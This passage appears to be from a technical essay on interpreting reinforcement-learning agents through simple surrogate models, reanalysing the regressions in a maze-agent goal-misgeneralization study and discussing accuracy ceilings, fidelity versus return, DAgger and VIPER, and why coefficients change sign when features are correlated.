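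### Braun's warning and the April analysis

In a reply to the post, Dan Braun urged caution in interpreting the positive coefficient, because when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading. He suggested plotting the correlations between the features and checking how much the coefficients changed on a different dataset. He added that the plot might help the group decide how far to trust the coefficients they had, though it would not give them new ones to rely on.

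Grietzer and Turner answered with a longer analysis in April 2023. The group included most of it in the paper that October. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes and kept 5,239 of the runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

The policy is stochastic, so a second run in the same maze might have ended differently. This randomness also makes the coefficient on path distance harder to interpret. Suppose a mouse heading for the cheese has a 2% chance (an invented number) of wandering off for good at each step. It would reach cheese 10 steps away 82% of the time, but cheese 30 steps away only 55% of the time. Path distance would then get a negative coefficient even if it had no influence on which way the mouse turned at the decision square. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge this problem. In their experiments with hand-edited mazes, described in a later section,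 they looked at the probability of the first step towards the cheese instead.

They first fitted a separate model to each of the eleven features. The table gives each model's accuracy and each feature's variance inflation factor (VIF), which is the factor by which correlation with the other features multiplies the sampling variance of that feature's coefficient.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | VIF in six-feature model | VIF in three-feature model |
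|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner region, straight line | 77.5% | 107.52 | – |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | 107.96 | 1.05 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 5.16 | 4.66 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 75.4% | 5.43 | 4.64 |
| Cheese to corner region, path | 73.5% | 8.01 | – |
| Cheese to corner square, path | 73.2% | 7.88 | – |
| Cheese to bottom-left of grid, straight line | 71.3% | – | – |
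| Decision square to corner square, straight line | 71.2% | – | – |
| Decision square to corner square, path | 70.9% | – | – |
| Decision square to corner region, path | 70.8% | – | – |
| Decision square to corner region, straight line | 70.8% | – | – |

Six features, all with negative coefficients, beat the base rate of 71.4%, and the group used only these six in the next step. The other five fell slightly short. A model can do worse than the base rate if it predicts failure in a few mazes and is usually wrong about them.

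The last row of the table shows the feature that had the coefficient of +1.326 in March. It was useless by itself, so this screening removed it before the group examined the correlations. But in March it had improved the predictions only when combined with other features, and testing features one at a time can't detect that.

Mini and colleagues treat a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 4 as a sign that features are too strongly correlated. The two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner have VIFs of about 108 because the corner square is part of the corner region, which makes the two measurements nearly the same. A VIF of 108 means that a coefficient's standard error is about ten times as large as it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Keeping only three features solves this problem for the distance to the corner. The path and straight-line distances to the cheese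 still have a correlation of 0.886, which leaves both VIFs above 4 and roughly doubles the standard errors of their coefficients.

### The fitted models

Grietzer fitted the six features together and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the mazes into training and test sets. He then fitted smaller and larger combinations of features. The first column shows the March model for comparison, although its base rate was different.

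| | March, four features | Six features | Three features | Three plus one | Three plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | −2.786 | −2.522 | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | −1.084 | −1.200 | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.523 | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Cheese to corner square, path | – | 1.142 | – | 1.099 | 0.038 |
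| Cheese to corner region, straight line | – | 0.282 | – | – | – |
| Cheese to corner region, path | – | −0.003 | – | – | – |
| Decision square to corner region, straight line | 1.326 | – | – | – | 1.239 |
| Intercept | – | 1.418 | 1.355 | 1.380 | 1.389 |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

In the six-feature model, the path distance from the cheese to the corner square has a coefficient of +1.142, but its coefficient was negative when it was the only feature. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the corner region also changes sign, and the one for the path distance to the region shrinks almost to zero. The coefficients for the other three features stay negative, and the group based its main model on those three. Leaving out the first three reduces accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

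Adding back one feature, the path distance from the cheese to the corner square, recovers all of this. The six-feature model also includes two near-duplicate features, both straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner. Their coefficients are −2.522 and +0.282, which add up to −2.240. The four-feature model contains only one of these distances, with a coefficient of −2.181. The data therefore determine the combined effect fairly well, but not how to divide it between the two distances.

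The last column brings back the distance whose positive coefficient was puzzling in March. Its coefficient is now +1.239, close to the earlier +1.326, and the model's accuracy is the highest in the table. The coefficient on the path distance from the cheese to the corner falls from 1.099 to 0.038, so the two added features must capture much the same information. With that coefficient so close to zero, the model is nearly the March model fitted to mazes with a different base rate, so the positive sign was not a fluke of the first sample.

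Grietzer preferred not to interpret either of the added features. He had found that such features helped only in models where their sign differed from the sign they had when used alone, that their contributions were not additive, and that their effects matched no mechanism he could think of. A later section discusses whether this makes them artefacts.

### The size of the coefficients

None of these coefficients can apply to raw distances in squares. If they did, placing the cheese ten squares from the corner would lower the log-odds by about 14 in the three-feature model. The intercept adds back only 1.355, so the model would predict failure in nearly every maze, but the mouse succeeded in 71.4% of them. The group must at least have subtracted the average from each feature.

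They almost certainly divided each feature by its standard deviation as well, though they do not report it. When a logistic regression has an intercept, its average predicted probability on the training data must equal the observed success rate. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the weighted sums roughly follow a bell curve, the three coefficients and the correlation of 0.886 imply an average of about 0.71, which agrees with the observed rate. If the features had been centred but still measured in squares, the predictions would have been far more extreme and their average much closer to one half.

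On this reading, the three-feature model gives the mouse a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. The chance drops to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, and to 57% if both distances to the cheese, which usually increase together, are one standard deviation longer.

Mini and colleagues ask readers not to rely on the sizes of these coefficients, which they call contingent and unreliable. They consider a coefficient's sign, and its stability from one model to another, better evidence. This is sensible for the two distances to the cheese, because adding one more feature to the model changes the coefficient for path distance from −0.577 to −1.211 even though the agent is the same.

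### What each feature adds

The group also removed the three features one at a time. The last row below shows the accuracy of the cheese-to-corner distance alone.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the cheese-to-corner distance | 75.9% |
| Without the path distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese-to-corner distance only | 77.3% |

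Removing both distances to the cheese causes a drop of 5.1 points, but removing either one alone causes a drop of less than 1. The agent's behaviour clearly varies with its distance from the cheese, but it is much harder to tell which kind of distance matters, because each is a good substitute for the other.

Each test set held about 1,050 mazes, so the 0.7 points lost without the straight-line distance come to about seven mazes. Averaging over several divisions makes the estimate steadier, but all the divisions use the same 5,239 mazes. Mini and colleagues point out that removing the path distance causes a similar loss, and they are already confident that path distance influences the agent. But their confidence comes partly from the hand-edited mazes, and they had much less success in editing the straight-line distance alone. The similar losses show that the two features are about equally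 useful for prediction, but not that the agent uses both.

Judged by accuracy alone, the path distance from the cheese to the corner deserves inclusion more than either distance to the cheese. Adding it to the three-feature model improves accuracy by 1.7 points. Grietzer rejected it because of its sign and because he could not explain it.

### The stability checks

Over the 2,000 random divisions, the three chosen features were the only ones whose coefficients never changed sign. The large number of divisions makes this test look stronger than it is. Each training set contains 80% of the mazes, so any two share most of their mazes and would give fairly similar coefficients even if a new batch of mazes gave different ones.

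The group then fitted models to 200 random subsets of the features. This is a better response to Braun's warning, because it shows how a feature's coefficient changes when correlated features are added or removed. According to the paper, the subsets were drawn from the six predictive features, and the coefficients of the three chosen features never changed sign. But six features have only 63 possible subsets, so many of the 200 models must have been repeats.

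Finally, Grietzer and Turner ran the agent on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, which was the strongest check because it used new data. Most of the findings held up, including which features predicted best and which changed sign. But removing the straight-line distance to the cheese from the three-feature model no longer reduced its accuracy. They called this surprising and gave it as their main reason for doubting that feature. They suspected that the agent's probabilities near the decision square would show a clearer effect than the final outcomes, but they did not collect those probabilities because it would have taken considerable extra work.

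### Where the post and the paper disagree

Mini and colleagues leave this failure out of the paper, writing only that their conclusions held on another dataset of 10,000 mazes. In the main text, they present the straight-line effect as evidence that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, though they are more cautious in the appendix. The April post had called the evidence for this effect weak, and Turner had said that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result in March. The paper is therefore more confident than the earlier, less formal post, but it gives no new regression evidence to justify the change.

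The coefficient for the same feature in the six-feature model is −0.523 in the post and +0.523 in the paper. The positive sign is very probably a misprint, because the coefficient is −0.516 in the three-feature model and −0.515 in the four-feature model, and the paper's argument depends on the sign staying the same.

The two accounts also differ on the cheese-to-corner distance, whose coefficient changed sign a few times across the 200 random subsets in the post but never in the paper. The post does not specify which features the subsets were drawn from. If they were drawn from all eleven, that might explain the difference. A few sign changes would not be alarming anyway, since some subsets contain a near-duplicate of this distance, and the model can then give one of the two a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one.

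The post and the paper also differ on how the group selected the mazes. In the post, the 5,239 runs are the ones with a decision square. In the paper, the group also removed mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 corner region, yet the number is the same, so one of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. Including those mazes could affect the coefficients. In the group's plots of 10,000 mazes, the mouse always reached cheese in that region, and its success rate fell unevenly at greater distances. The extra mazes would therefore add many easy successes close to the corner and probably make the cheese-to-corner distance look more important.

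Two smaller inconsistencies have little effect on the results. The post calls the gain from a fourth feature big and the paper calls it slight, but both refer to an increase of about 1.7 points. The post also lists the inverse of the straight-line distance as one of its measures, but the negative coefficients make sense only if the group used the distance itself.

### Networks trained with other cheese regions

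Mini and colleagues fitted the same three features to 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the networks with n = 1 and n = 2, which did not go after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

| Training region | Path distance to the cheese | Straight-line distance to the cheese | Cheese-to-corner distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
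| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

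The path distance and the cheese-to-corner distance have negative coefficients in every network. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is exactly zero in three networks, positive in one, and between −0.112 and zero in three more. With only 550 mazes, the L1 penalty can easily reduce a weak feature's coefficient to zero. So the table does not rule out a straight-line effect in the networks with a zero coefficient, but it gives little support to the idea that such an effect is common.

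The 5×5 row is for the network from the main analysis, and it shows how unreliable a single row can be. With 5,239 mazes, the path distance to the cheese had the larger coefficient in magnitude, −0.577 against −0.516. With about 550 mazes, the straight-line distance has the larger one, −0.745 against −0.348. The two coefficients add up to −1.093 in both cases, so only the split between the features changes, as with the near-duplicates in the six-feature model.

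The cheese-to-corner coefficient shows no clear trend as the training region grows. It might have been expected to shrink, because finding cheese all over a large region should weaken a network's tendency to favour the corner. But it is −1.726 for the 15×15 network, larger in magnitude than for the 5×5 network. Each row comes from a separate regression, and if the group standardised the features separately for each one, the units differ slightly from row to row. The coefficient also describes how the success rate changes with distance, so it can be large even for a network that reaches the cheese in most mazes.

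### Later work on the same task

No later reanalysis of these regressions seems to exist. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the activations of a network from the same study by Langosco and colleagues. Some groups of activations point towards the cheese when it is in the top-right 5×5 squares, but often towards the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a new implementation of the task to study training methods. One of its operations moves the cheese to a random square with probability α and otherwise to the top-left corner, so the corner an agent might learn to seek instead of the cheese is the top-left one, rather than the top-right one as in the 2023 mazes.

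## How accurate is the approximation, and by which measure?

The three-feature model of the maze agent was right in 82.4% of mazes. To judge that figure, we need to compare it with the accuracy of a rule that ignores the maze and the accuracy of the best possible model. Even a simple model with high accuracy might not be able to replace the agent, because a few errors in critical situations can ruin an episode.

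### The floor and the ceiling

Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese is right in 71.4% of the mazes and wrong in 28.6%. The three-feature model is wrong in 17.6%, so it removes this share of the trivial rule's errors:

(82.4 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4) ≈ 0.38.

The same correction helps when comparing results from different samples. The best model of April 2023 and the four-feature model of March both remove about 46% of the errors. The April model was 1.2 points more accurate, but the base rate was also higher in April.

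Accuracy also has a ceiling, because the policy is stochastic. If the agent in the coin game gets the coin with probability p in some situation, the best prediction is the more likely outcome, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). No model can be more accurate than the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all situations. If p is 0.9 in half of them and 0.6 in the rest, the ceiling is

(0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

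A model that gave the exact value of p every time would still predict the wrong outcome in a quarter of cases. In this example, it would do no better than always guessing that the agent gets the coin, since that is the more likely outcome in every case.

Mini and colleagues ran their agent once in each maze, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the agent's randomness. A second run in each maze would narrow the possible range of the accuracy ceiling. If a is the share of mazes in which both runs end the same way, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. In the coin example a is 0.67, which puts the ceiling between 67% and 79%. If the maze agent's ceiling were 90% (an invented figure), the three-feature model would have gained 11.0 of the 18.6 points available above the base rate, or 59%.

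The choice of features further lowers the highest accuracy the model can reach, because it has to make the same prediction for any two mazes with the same three distances, even if the agent behaves differently in them.

When the target is a single action, the analyst can avoid the accuracy ceiling caused by randomness by fitting the surrogate to the action probabilities that the network outputs. If the network gives "up" a probability of 0.60 and the surrogate gives it 0.58, the error is 0.02, and a perfect surrogate would have no error. A surrogate fitted to recorded actions has to predict the result of a random draw. The network doesn't output the probability of reaching the cheese, which depends on many steps, so an analyst would have to estimate it from repeated runs.

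### Log loss and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Log loss, which logistic regression minimises, also depends on how confident the prediction was. For each case it is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. A correct prediction made with probability 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, and one made with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. If the predictions are wrong, the losses are 0.71 and 4.6.

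In the coin example, always predicting 0.75 gives an average log loss of 0.562, and predicting the true 0.9 or 0.6 gives 0.499. Log loss therefore reveals an improvement that accuracy misses. The remaining 0.499 is due to the agent's randomness. With access to the action probabilities, an analyst can separate the two parts exactly:

−Σ π(a | s) ln π̂(a | s) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ π̂),

where π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the surrogate's and the sum runs over the actions. The entropy H(π) measures how random the agent is in that state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π̂) measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the agent's, and it is zero when they match.

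Log loss is sensitive to a few confident mistakes. For example, the agent may have taken the same action in every training example that reaches a particular leaf of a decision tree. If the tree then gives every other action a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite if the agent takes a different action even once at that leaf in the evaluation data.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the event happens in about 80% of the cases to which it gives 0.8. To check this, an analyst groups the cases by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the observed frequency. Overfitted models tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while an L1 penalty pulls predictions towards the base rate and can pull them too far. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that predicts the base rate of 0.714 for every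 maze is perfectly calibrated on the maze data but doesn't distinguish easy mazes from hard ones.

### Fidelity and return

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match the agent's in a set of recorded states, while return is the reward the surrogate accumulates when it plays the game by itself. The two need to be reported separately, as they are in some recent work. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to accelerate. It measures fidelity as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the agent's actions, and performance as the surrogate's return divided by the agent's, a ratio that should be close to 1.

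*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports cases in which the two measures disagree. Li, Siddique and Cao designed SILVER for agents with two actions. It uses Shapley values, which divide the agent's output among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when its value is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

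Qian and Zhao extended the method to Atari games with more actions. They computed a list of Shapley values for each state and grouped the lists into as many clusters as the game has actions. For each pair of clusters, they picked the state closest to halfway between them and recorded the agent's action there. They fitted the surrogates only to these boundary states. MsPacman has nine actions and so 36 pairs of clusters, while RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs.

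In MsPacman, a logistic surrogate matched its agent's action in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched a different agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than that agent. Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity measures how well a surrogate agrees with its agent, which may differ from how well the surrogate performs the task.

The 82.9% fidelity is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action. If, hypothetically, an agent took the same action in 80% of states, a surrogate that always took that action would have 80% fidelity. The tree with 54.7% fidelity may have outscored the agent because it happened to choose better actions in states where the agent plays badly. Its lead was also slight, and could be due to variation in game scores between episodes.

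### Decisive states and compounding errors

In many states the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose the agent in the coin game crosses an open floor by going up six times and then right six times. A surrogate that alternates between the two directions reaches the same square in the same number of steps, even though it often chooses a different action from the agent. Another surrogate copies the agent at every step except one, where it turns into a dead end and runs out of moves, so it has higher fidelity than the first surrogate but a lower return.

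A surrogate can disagree with the original agent less often than another surrogate does and still earn much less reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example, an artificial problem in which episodes last T steps and the original agent earns a reward of T. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the agent in a share of its steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but it earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in a share that does not shrink as episodes get longer, but it earns T − α, where α is between 0 and 1.

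Errors can also lead to more errors, because each action affects which states come next. Suppose a surrogate picks the wrong action in 1% of the states that the agent visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the surrogate would make one error per episode on average. But if the first error leads to unfamiliar states where all its later choices are wrong, it makes about 37 on average. Its fidelity is then about 63% on the states it visits itself, compared with 99% on the states the agent visits.

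*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. A surrogate with error rate ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, so doubling the length of an episode can quadruple the errors. The damage is much smaller if the surrogate can recover from its errors. If one wrong action loses at most u in reward when the expert takes over afterwards, the surrogate loses at most uTε in total compared with the expert, where ε is now its error rate on the states it visits itself. In a game where a wrong step takes only a few moves to correct, u stays small however long the episode lasts, but in a driving task where one error can cause a crash, u can be as large as all the remaining reward.

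### Three kinds of surrogate in three games

Qian and colleagues dropped the boundary states in their later method, ReShap, and fitted the surrogates to every state the agent visited. They used agents trained with three standard algorithms. DQN learns a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value, whereas A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's return. In LunarLander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly.

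| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

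The last row also shows that a surrogate with higher fidelity can earn a lower return. The tree matched the DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return, while logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and earned almost twice the agent's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary check. That suits engineers who want to replace the agent, but a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return must differ from it in some important way.

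Reporting a surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's can mislead when the agent's return is small. Suppose an agent earns 20 and its surrogate earns 40. The surrogate scores 200%, but the same 20-point gain over an agent that earns 200 would score only 110%. This may explain some of the extreme figures for LunarLander. A fairer ratio would first subtract the return of a trivial policy, such as one that acts at random, from both returns, just as accuracy can be corrected for the base rate.

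The poor results for linear regression aren't evidence against weighted sums in general, because logistic regression uses them too. Qian and colleagues made linear regression predict the action's number and rounded the result, but these numbers are arbitrary labels. In LunarLander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right is 2, which fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues call this use of regression ill-posed.

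It also makes the coefficients hard to interpret, even though LunarLander's eight features are mostly physical quantities such as speed and angle. In the linear model of the PPO agent, vertical velocity has a coefficient of −2.69, so increasing it by one unit lowers the predicted action number by 2.69, holding the other features fixed. The encoder features in the two Atari games are even less meaningful than LunarLander's.

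The table leaves out the A2C agents in the Atari games because each always took the same action. In MsPacman the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and in RoadRunner it chose action 4 in all 278,159. A surrogate that ignores its inputs and repeats that action has a fidelity of 100% and earns the same return as the agent. The base rate is also 100%, so the agent's behaviour has no variation for features to explain.

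A milder version of this problem affects other agents. In the tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman, one branch contains 76,141 states, and the agent took the same action in 99.7% of them. States like these raise a surrogate's average fidelity without testing whether it can reproduce the harder choices.

Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels of tests, but they measured fidelity and return on the full trees. The scores therefore don't show how faithful the printed trees are, which is what matters to someone who uses those trees to understand the agent.

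They also asked 50 participants to work out which action a decision tree for MsPacman would choose in four states, and recorded their answers, response times and reported trust in the tree. This can show whether people can follow a tree, but not whether the tree matches the agent. The participants may also have seen a different tree from the one in the ReShap results. The questions give values such as 6,909.6 for feature 2 and 15,111.7 for feature 12, which fit the thresholds of the tree Qian and Zhao had published earlier. The ReShap tree begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

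### Training on the surrogate's own states

In 2010, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy for compounding errors. The agent first plays some episodes, and the analyst fits a surrogate to its choices. The surrogate then plays, and the analyst records the states it reaches and the action the agent would have taken in each. The analyst adds these examples to the dataset and fits the next surrogate to all of it. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the surrogate's own mistakes lead to and the actions the agent would take there. The analyst keeps the surrogate that does best in validation.

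Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one surrogate will have an error rate on the states it visits itself that is close to the best single surrogate's average error on all the collected data. If no weighted sum of the chosen features can reproduce the agent's choices, that average error is high and the guarantee has little value.

DAgger needs an agent that can give its action for any state, which is a burden for a human driver but easy for a trained network. However, DAgger changes what the coefficients describe, because they also average over states that the agent would rarely or never reach by itself. If the aim is to describe the agent's normal behaviour, a surrogate fitted only to the states the agent itself visits may be better, even if it would quickly fail if it played in the agent's place.

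Bastani and colleagues adapted DAgger in 2018 to give decisive states more weight. Their algorithm, VIPER, fits decision trees and weights each state by

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the expected return under the agent's policy and the expected return after the worst available action. It draws training states in proportion to this weight. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they played Atari Pong perfectly from a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could formally verify, and a tree with hundreds of nodes may be suitable for that and still be too large for a person to understand.

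VIPER's weight for a state depends on the worst action there, which the surrogate may be unlikely to take. Beside a cliff, for example, one action is fatal and the others may all be equally good. VIPER gives this state a high weight even if the surrogate confuses only the harmless actions. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

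Lopez-Miguel and colleagues still use DAgger in ORCAID, which divides the states into regions and fits a separate linear formula in each. To prevent drift from the start, they also group the states the agent visited into clusters, add a little random noise to the cluster centres, and record the agent's action at the resulting points. These points cover the area around the agent's usual path and stop frequently visited states from dominating the fit. But rare regions then count as much as common ones, so the average error over these points can differ from the average over the states the agent visits. On nine control tasks, they report higher fidelity and smaller models than existing methods, with performance maintained.

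### What a guarantee about return is worth

The linear distillation method of Dispoto and colleagues does not need repeated questions to the agent. Its objective, which rewards high-advantage actions and penalises departures from the agent's probabilities, comes from a lower bound on the surrogate's return:

J(surrogate) − J(agent) ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

J is the expected discounted return, A is the expected advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states the agent visits, and D measures the difference between the two policies in the state where they differ most. The surrogate's return is sure to be close to the agent's if the surrogate's actions lose little advantage and its action probabilities are close to the agent's in every state.

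The bound is very loose for typical discount factors. If γ is 0.99, D² is multiplied by 495,000. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if D is below about 0.014. A weighted sum is unlikely to match a complex agent that closely in the state where they differ most. The method also doesn't use the bound's multiplier, and in their control tasks Dispoto and colleagues multiplied the penalty on differences by 0.01 or even 0.001. The bound therefore explains why the objective has two parts, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

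In the trading experiment, the agent could buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss from the next price change, with no transaction costs. Dispoto and colleagues note that planning further ahead brought little or no benefit, so a wrong decision cost one step's profit and compounding errors were not a concern. The surrogate followed the larger side of the market.

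Dispoto and colleagues compared the profits of the surrogate and the agent over six runs, but did not measure fidelity, which is how often the two made the same decision. A rule that the agent doesn't follow would still pass the profit comparison if it were profitable enough. Fidelity would have been better evidence for their claim that the agent learned the rule, especially if measured in the states where the price then moved sharply.

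### Where the errors are

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still fail in a particular region. Suppose a model of the coin game is 90% accurate overall, but the coin is behind a wall in 8% of the situations and the model is right in only 40% of those. Its accuracy everywhere else is about 94%. To find such regions, analysts plot the residuals, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted, against each feature and against properties that the model leaves out. If the residuals are mostly positive in one region and mostly negative in another, the model is missing something systematic.

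An analyst could also examine the largest residuals individually, starting with the mazes in which the model gave a high probability of success but the mouse failed. If the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner in many of them, a model of a two-way choice would be too simple.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) shows how much fidelity can vary within one dataset. He trained a neural network to predict California house values and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for that group, but only 29% for the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes. Errors can't compound across these single predictions, so the drop comes entirely from applying the surrogate outside the income range it was fitted on.

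In the middle group, the surrogate had predicted the true values clearly less well than the network did. Among the 10% with the highest incomes, it predicted them better than the network. Fidelity was again about 65%, but the network itself was much less accurate in this group. Similarly, a surrogate can earn a higher return than the agent in situations that the agent handles badly, without any improvement in fidelity.

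In another of Eshbaugh's tests, on medical insurance costs, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them accounted for 78%. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed evidently mattered a lot for predicting costs. An analyst who read only the surrogate's coefficients would have missed much of what made the network better than a simple model.

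Testing the model on a new sample of the same kind of situation can't reveal most of these problems. The second batch of 10,000 mazes, for instance, tested whether the results depended on which mazes were in the first batch. Testing the model on a different distribution would mean using only very large mazes, or only mazes with the cheese far from the corner. A drop in fidelity there could mean that the agent behaves differently in such mazes, or that the formula was only ever a good approximation for ordinary ones.

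Such tests can also distinguish between surrogates that look equally accurate on ordinary data. Vidal and Ferry point out that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy using different features. A model of the maze agent that uses the path distance to the cheese and one that uses the straight-line distance would agree in most random mazes, because the two distances are strongly correlated. They would make different predictions in mazes where the cheese is just behind a wall and the path to it is long.

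## Why do coefficients change size and sign when features are correlated or added?

When Grietzer added one more distance to the three-feature maze model, the coefficient on the path distance to the cheese more than doubled. The coefficients on some other distances changed sign between models, although the agent stayed the same. This problem is common enough in economics that Kennedy compiled a long list of its possible causes in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* and complained that textbooks barely discuss them.

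Coefficients can change for two reasons, which people often confuse. The first is noise. Correlated features make coefficients hard to estimate, so another sample of situations might have given a different size or sign. The second is a change in what the coefficient measures. A coefficient describes the effect of its feature with the model's other features held fixed, and adding a feature changes what is held fixed. Collecting more data reduces only the noise. Leamer (2015), in *S-values*, uses a separate number for each problem, with the t-value (an estimate divided by its standard error) for sampling uncertainty and an "s-value" for uncertainty about which features belong in the model.

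### Two correlated features

Suppose the analyst of the coin game reads from the network the log-odds of stepping towards the coin. This outcome is a number, so she can use ordinary linear regression, where the algebra is exact. Her features are the path distance to the coin, x₁, and the straight-line distance, x₂. She standardises the outcome and both features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fits

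ŷ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂.

Least squares chooses the coefficients that leave the errors uncorrelated with both features. If r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the outcome with the two features, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the features, this requires

r_y1 = b₁ + r₁₂b₂

r_y2 = r₁₂b₁ + b₂.

Multiplying the second equation by r₁₂ and subtracting it from the first removes b₂, which gives

b₁ = (r_y1 − r₁₂r_y2) / (1 − r₁₂²).

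The formula for b₂ is the same with the two features swapped. Let r₁₂ be 0.886, the correlation between the two distances to the cheese in the maze study, and let r_y1 be −0.40 and r_y2 be −0.50, which are invented. Then

b₁ = (−0.40 + 0.443) / 0.215 ≈ +0.20

b₂ = (−0.50 + 0.354) / 0.215 ≈ −0.68.

When path length is the only feature in the model, a longer path is associated with lower log-odds of stepping towards the coin, but when straight-line distance is added, it is associated with higher log-odds. Both results are true of the same data because the first coefficient describes differences across all states, while the second describes differences among states with the same straight-line distance to the coin.

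Another way to get b₁ is to subtract from the path distance the part that the straight-line distance predicts, then divide the remainder's covariance with the outcome by its variance. The remainder, x₁ − 0.886x₂, is roughly the length of the detour around the walls. Its covariance with the outcome is +0.043 and its variance is 0.215, so b₁ is again 0.20. This coefficient is noticeable even though the correlation between the detour and the outcome is only 0.09. The standard deviation of the detour is 0.46, so increasing the path distance by one unit while the straight-line distance stays fixed is a change of more than two standard deviations, and the data contain few comparisons that extreme.

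The sign of b₁ differs from the sign of r_y1 when

r₁₂ · r_y2 / r_y1 > 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.886 × 1.25, or about 1.11. Since r₁₂ lies between −1 and 1, only the feature with the weaker correlation to the outcome can change sign. The example is near the point where b₁ changes sign, since b₁ would be almost exactly zero if r_y2 were −0.45.

Leamer's s-value is the average of a coefficient's estimates with and without the other feature, divided by half the absolute difference between them. A magnitude below 1 means the two estimates have opposite signs. For the path distance, the estimates are 0.20 and −0.40, so the s-value is −0.33. For the straight-line distance, they are −0.68 and −0.50, so the s-value is −6.6.

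### What a coefficient picks up from an omitted feature

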